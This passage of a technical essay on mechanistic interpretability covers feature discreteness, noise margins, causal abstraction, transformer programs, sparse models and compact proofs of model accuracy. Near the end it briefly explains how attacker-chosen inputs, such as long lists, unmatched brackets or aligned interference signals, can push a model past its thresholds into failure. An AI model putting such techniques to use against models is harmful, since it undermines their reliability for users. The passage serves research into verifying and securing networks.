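In Gemma at 6 bits, almost half of the features failed to survive, but none had a correlation below 0.5. If the model restored each feature to a fixed level, small errors should disappear until they exceeded the noise margin. The gradual decline is therefore evidence against strong restoration, but it isn't decisive. Features could have different margins, and a correlation of 0.7 could mean either slightly wrong strengths on many tokens or complete flips on a few. Rounding also damages the weights that would do the correcting.

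Features with high peak strengths were the most likely to survive rounding. When Gemma's weights were rounded to 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. This would happen if rounding added similar amounts of noise to strong and weak features. Deleting the smallest weights instead of rounding them damaged mostly the same features, so their vulnerability isn't specific to rounding.

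Perplexity improved at 7 bits even though nearly a fifth of Gemma's features didn't survive. The model's predictions can therefore be insensitive to considerable changes in the features an SAE finds. This insensitivity is not the same as error correction, and the SAE's features may also not match the ones the model uses.

### Dividing a continuous quantity into regions

Features can look nearly on or off even when they represent something continuous. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE to Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs 3D objects. Most features were active in stripes, each covering a particular region or set of regions along an axis. The researchers had expected a few features whose strengths would increase steadily along each axis.

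They then removed features gradually, in steps of 5%, and measured the error in the reconstructed object. Across 848,000 tests, the error typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding to a new position. The jump in error was sharper for features with a larger effect.

Squared error, like KL divergence in the plateau experiments, starts out flat even for a linear decoder. But a linear decoder's curve would be steepest at the end, so the flattening at the end is better evidence than the flat start that this decoder treats the feature as on or off. As with activation plateaus, the flattening shows how later layers respond to different feature strengths, not that the distribution of those strengths has two peaks.

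Miao and colleagues suggest that discrete features arise because training changes a feature's direction most when the feature is strong. But the random noise that Dora-VAE adds to its compressed code could be responsible instead, as in semantic hashing. They didn't compare Dora-VAE with a version trained without noise.

Anthropic researchers found a similar division into regions in 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line. Each SAE feature was active over a range of counts that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges. But the average activations for successive counts lay along a smooth curve, mostly contained in a six-dimensional space for counts up to 150. Each feature covered part of this curve, so describing the features as separate switches would hide the continuous quantity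 they represented together.

The curve's shape helps keep different counts apart. If 150 counts lay along a straight line of length 20, neighbouring counts would be 0.13 apart. A curve that bends through several dimensions can be much longer without going further from the centre. If it were ten times as long, neighbouring counts would be about 1.3 apart along it, so the same noise would blur them less, though the wider gaps wouldn't correct errors along the curve. The researchers also found attention heads that rotate this curve to compare the count with the text's line width and detect when the line is about to end.

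### Circles for days and months

Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B also arrange the days of the week in a circle, like the loop that Wurgaft and colleagues steered along, and the months of the year in another. A single on/off feature can't represent a day's position on the circle, because the position takes two numbers, like the coordinates of a point on a clock face. Engels and colleagues then moved activations around the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered the same kind of question about dates. The answers changed to match, which shows that the models used the circle.

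A network that represents the days of the week on a circle could still use just seven discrete positions. If they were evenly spaced, they would be about 51° apart, and a state with an error of less than about 26° would still be closest to the right day. For twelve evenly spaced months, the limit would be 15°. A network that moved each state to the nearest day after every layer could correct many small errors. Without this correction, three 10° errors in the same direction would move the state closer to the wrong day.

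Engels and colleagues also looked at how Mistral 7B represents phrases for times within a day, such as early or late on Monday. They found signs that the circle was continuous, with these times falling between the days. Rounding to the nearest day would erase the time of day. The model might still round the position when it only has to name a day, so one representation could be continuous in some contexts and discrete in others.

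### Several waves for one answer

A network can also reach a discrete answer reliably by combining continuous values. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network represents each number a by the sines and cosines of 2πka/113 for a few frequencies k. It combines these to find the corresponding waves for a + b, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

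Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but with only one frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, so tiny errors could change the result. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.59, a margin of 2.41. Making a single wave five times as strong would give a margin of only 0.0077, about 300 times smaller.

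The margin is wide because the five waves are high at different wrong answers and all peak together only at the right one. At the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away from the right one, the waves with frequencies 14, 35 and 42 are all above 0.94, but the wave with frequency 41 is only 0.34 and the one with frequency 52 is −0.65.

With a margin of 2.41, the network still gives the right answer if every score is off by up to 1.2. This protection comes from redundancy, as in von Neumann's bundles of wires, except that the waves carry different, complementary information instead of identical copies. The method does not require the network to restore each wave to a proper value along the way, so errors can remain until the output, where choosing the highest-scoring number discards them.

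## Replacing a network's internals with a discrete description

A single formula describes most of what the network for addition modulo 113 does, but most networks are far more complicated. Before replacing a network with a simpler discrete model, people need to test whether the model describes the network's internal computation, because two systems can give the same answers by different methods.

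### Causal abstraction

The standard test is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define precisely. A researcher assigns each variable of the simple model its own part of the network, such as a group of neurons, and chooses a rule that translates the activations there into a value of the variable. The translation ignores the rest of the network. Let τ translate a state of the network into a state of the simple model, and let ω translate an intervention on one into an intervention on the other. The simple model H is an exact abstraction of the network L if

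τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, a researcher can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first and run the simple model, and both routes lead to the same state.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they match in only one. The simple model has one intermediate variable for each pair, which records whether its shapes match, and outputs "true" when the two variables have the same value.

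A simplified version of their hand-built network represents a triangle by 1, a square by 3 and a pentagon by 6. It computes the differences p and q within the two pairs, followed by the score

|p − q| − 0.9(p + q).

It answers "false" if the score is positive and "true" otherwise. For a triangle and a square followed by a square and a pentagon, p is 2 and q is 3. The score is −3.5, so the answer is "true". If a researcher copies in the value of p from a run where the first pair was two pentagons, p becomes 0, the score rises to 0.3, and the answer changes to "false". The matching intervention on the simple model changes the first variable from "different" to "same", and the model's answer also becomes "false".

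This kind of patching is called an interchange intervention. In this small network, every such swap gives the same answer in both models, but the network has no noise margin when both pairs match. The score is then exactly 0, and an error that shifts p from 0 to 0.1 raises the score to 0.01 and makes the answer wrong. Interchange interventions can't reveal this weakness because they insert only values that some real input produces, so a good abstraction is not evidence of restoration.

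Trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate.

An average can hide large errors. Geiger and colleagues also describe a model of addition that works only with multiples of 10. If it rounds each number down before adding, 17 + 25 becomes 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The average error is 4.5, and the largest is 10. Some definitions of approximate abstraction use the largest error, which is the relevant one when a single failure would be serious.

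### How errors add up over many layers

In a deep network, a description that is nearly right at every layer can still be badly wrong by the end. Suppose it predicts each layer's output to within δ, and each layer multiplies any error it inherits by λ. After n layers, the error is at most

δ(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(n−1)).

If λ is below 1, this total stays below δ/(1 − λ) however many layers there are. With δ = 0.02 and λ = 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.1. After 40 layers with the same δ, it can reach 0.8 if λ = 1 and about 8.9 if λ = 1.1. If the noise margin is 0.4, the description is safe at any depth when λ = 0.8, but it can fail after 20 layers when λ = 1 and after 12 when λ = 1.1.

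Contraction would also make a network easier to check. If every state within the margin at one layer leads to a state within the margin at the next, people can verify the layers one at a time. The work then grows in proportion to the number of layers rather than the number of possible paths through them. Chains of logic gates are reliable because each gate keeps its signal within a margin in the same way.

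To give a guarantee, λ has to cover the most sensitive direction as well as typical ones. In the small Pythia models that Farid measured, each layer amplified errors in that direction by a factor of about 10. A bound based on this figure allows errors to grow by a factor of about a million over six layers. The real growth is much smaller, but a bound with only one number per layer can't account for the layers having different sensitive directions.

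### Turning recurrent networks into programs

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automatically converted recurrent networks into Python programs. For each of 62 small tasks, such as adding two binary numbers, they searched for the smallest network that was perfectly accurate in tests. They then simplified its weights without changing what it computed, partly by describing the hidden state in more convenient coordinates and rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

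Next, the method looks for discrete structure in the hidden states. In the network for binary addition, the states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. In other networks, the states lay on a grid that represented whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so they can represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method then makes a table of how the network moves between these states and searches for a short formula that fits the table. For binary addition, it recovered the usual procedure, in which the new carry is 1 if at least two of the three input bits (the two digits and the old carry) are 1.

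Simplifying the weights made a large difference to the extracted code. One network had to add the last five numbers it had read. Without simplification, the program extracted from it contained constants such as 198 and 483, but with simplification it just stored five numbers and added them.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 that the method solved. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that a network could learn perfectly, so the method's 30 failures occurred when extracting the program. In some cases, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong numbers in the table. In others, such as finding the most frequent digit, the network used continuous variables and had no small set of states.

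Michaud and colleagues also used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the extracted adder is correct for any binary numbers. The proof covers the program, not the network, which they tested only on short inputs. On much longer numbers, the network would keep matching the program only if errors in its hidden state didn't build up.

### Forcing a transformer to use discrete codes

Researchers have also built discreteness into networks instead of looking for it afterwards. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) gave the components of existing transformers discrete outputs and then trained the models further. Their method replaces a component's output with the sum of the k most similar vectors, called codes, from a learned list. A small error in the output disappears completely if it doesn't change which codes are most similar, much as a logic gate removes small errors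 in its input. However, an error already in the residual stream stays there, because the component only adds its codes to the stream.

The first experiment used four-layer models trained on sequences from a machine with 100 states. When each codebook could use only one code at a time, individual codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the MLPs' codes for one state with those for another shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to those for the second state. But only 63.7% of the transitions this model generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original model. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the share of valid transitions to 95.8%. Using codebooks only on the attention heads, with one code each, gave 96.4% but left the MLPs' outputs continuous.

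Tamkin and colleagues then applied the method to a 24-layer language model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. The table shows how often each version predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Codes used at a time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codes | – | 50.5% |
| 410M, codes on attention heads | 8 | 46.7% |
| 410M, codes on attention heads | 64 | 48.4% |
| 410M, codes on MLPs | 100 | 42.5% |
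| 410M, codes on MLPs in 16 groups | 64 per group | 48.5% |
| 160M, no codes | – | 46.8% |

With eight codes per attention head, the larger model was only about as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size. Some codes had clear meanings, and switching on codes for a topic such as dragons made the model write about it. Tamkin and colleagues note that people can overlook information carried by a neuron's weak activations, a problem that on/off codes avoid.

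A model with discrete states can still have too many of them to check. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 ways to choose eight codes from a list of 10,000. People can therefore understand such a model only if each code means roughly the same thing in different combinations.

### Transformers that are equivalent to programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer that converts exactly into Python code. Its residual stream is divided into slots, most of which hold a variable with a fixed set of values. In the basic design, each attention head reads particular variables, uses a table to choose one token to attend to, and copies one of that token's variables into a new slot. Each MLP acts as a lookup table. Gradient descent can't adjust discrete choices directly, so training adjusts the probability of each choice, and the finished program keeps the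 most likely ones.

The programs reached over 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks, including reversing and sorting sequences of up to eight tokens. On the other two they reached 98.4% and 75.7%. With longer sequences and larger vocabularies, their accuracy fell faster than that of ordinary transformers, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. A program did better than an ordinary transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, scoring 76.1 against 70.5 on a standard measure. Friedman and colleagues think the main problem is training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

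An exact program isn't necessarily easy to understand. One of the sorting programs had about 300 lines and relied on many rules of thumb. For example, one attention head attended to a 1 at early positions and a 4 at later ones, and made those digits more likely in certain places in the answer. *Weights to Code* (2026) extends this approach with a design called the Discrete Transformer.

### Removing most of the weights

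*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* takes a less restrictive approach and leaves activations continuous. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The sparse models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. The circuit that chose between a single and a double closing quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected the opening mark, another recorded its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the string.

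These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to explain the largest models completely this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated this change into the ordinary one, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

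Some features in these models carry information in their strength, so a full explanation has to cover how strong they are as well as when they are on. A strict test of a discrete description would be to swap any two values it treats as the same and check that the model still performs as well. The sparse models came close to passing this test on some tasks but not on others.

### Proofs and unexplained noise

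An explanation of how a network works can also reduce the computation needed to prove that the network is accurate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so they could test them all. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

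The models attended more to larger numbers and copied the number they attended to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplied its share of attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. One proof uses the model's basic structure and a mathematical property of attention to show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the corresponding full sequences. Faster proofs use more of the explanation but give weaker guarantees.

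| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Test sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Faster proof | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Faster proof without the "mean+diff" step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantees differ because a proof must use the worst possible value for everything it leaves unexplained.

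The "mean+diff" step uses knowledge of a model's structure to tighten a guarantee. Suppose two terms both depend on a number y. The first is 10 when y = 1 and −10 when y = 2, and the second is about −10 and 10 for those same values, so the total is always close to 0. Bounding each term separately by its worst case gives about −20, because it uses two different values of y at once. The step removes most of this gap by moving the average effect of y from the second term into the first, so that only small variations remain to be bounded separately.

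Gross and colleagues couldn't always find such a step. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices, and they could replace this product with a much simpler matrix with little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately would shorten the proof, but the proof would then have to assume that the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so it guaranteed almost nothing.

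They suspect there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across layers, and cite Hänni and colleagues' results on networks with random weights. One option they suggest is to accept arguments about typical noise and give up the worst-case guarantee. Restoration with a known margin could help because a proof could discard small errors after each layer instead of carrying them forward. They couldn't test this with their one-layer models.

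### Can people ignore interference weights?

In larger networks, some of the unexplained noise probably comes from superposition. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines the effective weight from each feature in one layer to each feature in a later one. Some of these weights, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights, exist only because features overlap. If feature A is supposed to activate feature B, and feature C overlaps with A by 0.1, then C also activates B at a tenth of the strength. Interference weights affect the network's output, but they don't improve it and often make it slightly worse.

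Two versions of a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions were trained from different random starting weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both versions, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, some useful weights were no larger than the interference weights, so a simple cut-off couldn't separate them. Removing each weight in turn and measuring the effect would be more reliable, but 10 million features have 100 trillion weights between them. Estimates that need less computation looked promising in the toy model.

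If people could ignore interference weights, they would have much less to check. Olah and colleagues think people probably can when checking alignment, meaning whether a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intended, but they aren't fully convinced. The argument is that the weights behind a learned behaviour form for a reason during training, whereas interference weights are accidental. Olah and colleagues also mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. A security check might therefore need to include interference weights.

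### Inputs outside the tested range

Researchers usually measure noise margins on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose unusual ones. One of the weight-sparse models had to close a list with either one bracket or two. It averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens and compared this average with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.075, for example, one open bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1, so the model answers correctly. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model closes just one.

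The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list could also make the sparse model close two brackets after the list. A description with only two states, "simple list" and "nested list", would have missed these weaknesses. The researchers found them because they also understood the continuous average behind the decision.

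Signals that are too weak to matter individually can also add up. A TTL gate has voltage limits for each input wire, but a neuron sums hundreds or thousands of inputs before applying its threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, one interference signal of 0.01 has no effect, and 400 of them with random signs typically sum to only about 0.2. But if an attacker finds an input that makes all 400 positive, they sum to 4. Tests on ordinary text could easily miss this because such an input might never occur by chance.

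### Regions without a name

Even a reliable discrete state may not match a concept that people use. The early stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in Qwen2, for example, seemed to depend more on a passage's last token than on its meaning. Geiger and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with an example from philosophy of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecks at a target because the target is crimson, since it would also peck at a scarlet one. The right description uses the distinction that the bird's behaviour depends on, which is between red and other colours.

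The divisions that matter to a network's behaviour might have no name in any human language. People could still prove that a description based on them matches the network, and use it to predict outputs. But they would find it harder to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, because rules such as "never help with this kind of request" use human concepts.

### Interventions that mislead

An intervention can change a network's output as expected and still support the wrong description. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but later layers read only the second, which is 0 for both prompts. Patching either coordinate from A into B has no effect on the output.

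Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal between the two coordinates. This moves B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), where its position along the diagonal matches A's. The second coordinate is now 1, which neither prompt produces, so the output can change. This makes the diagonal seem to carry the difference between the prompts, although the network doesn't use it for that.

Makelov and colleagues found an example of this in the two-name task that Wang and colleagues studied. A direction in one MLP layer appeared to encode the positions of the names, even though that layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They consider patching in the residual stream less prone to this problem, and found a direction there that also passed further tests. In the two-coordinate example, a researcher could detect the mistake by removing the part of the diagonal that doesn't affect later layers.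 This leaves only the second coordinate, and patching it has no effect.

The translation between the network and the simple model can also be too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, the translation can run the algorithm itself. If every input produces a different activation, the translation could in principle be a huge table that lists the values of the algorithm's variables for each activation. A perfect score for interchange interventions would then be no evidence of how the network works.

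Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a nonlinear translation. But small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols use clearly nonlinear representations, so this restriction could hide real structure. Without the restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a translation for greater accuracy.

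Error correction could provide a different restriction. Researchers could decide whether to give two nearby activations the same discrete value based on whether later layers bring them closer together. They could check this by disturbing each activation and following the result. An arbitrary table would fail this test wherever it gave different values to activations that the network merges. Casey's theorem supports this approach for robust recurrent networks. In transformers, the approach would work only for variables that have separate regions, and continuous variables would still need another restriction.
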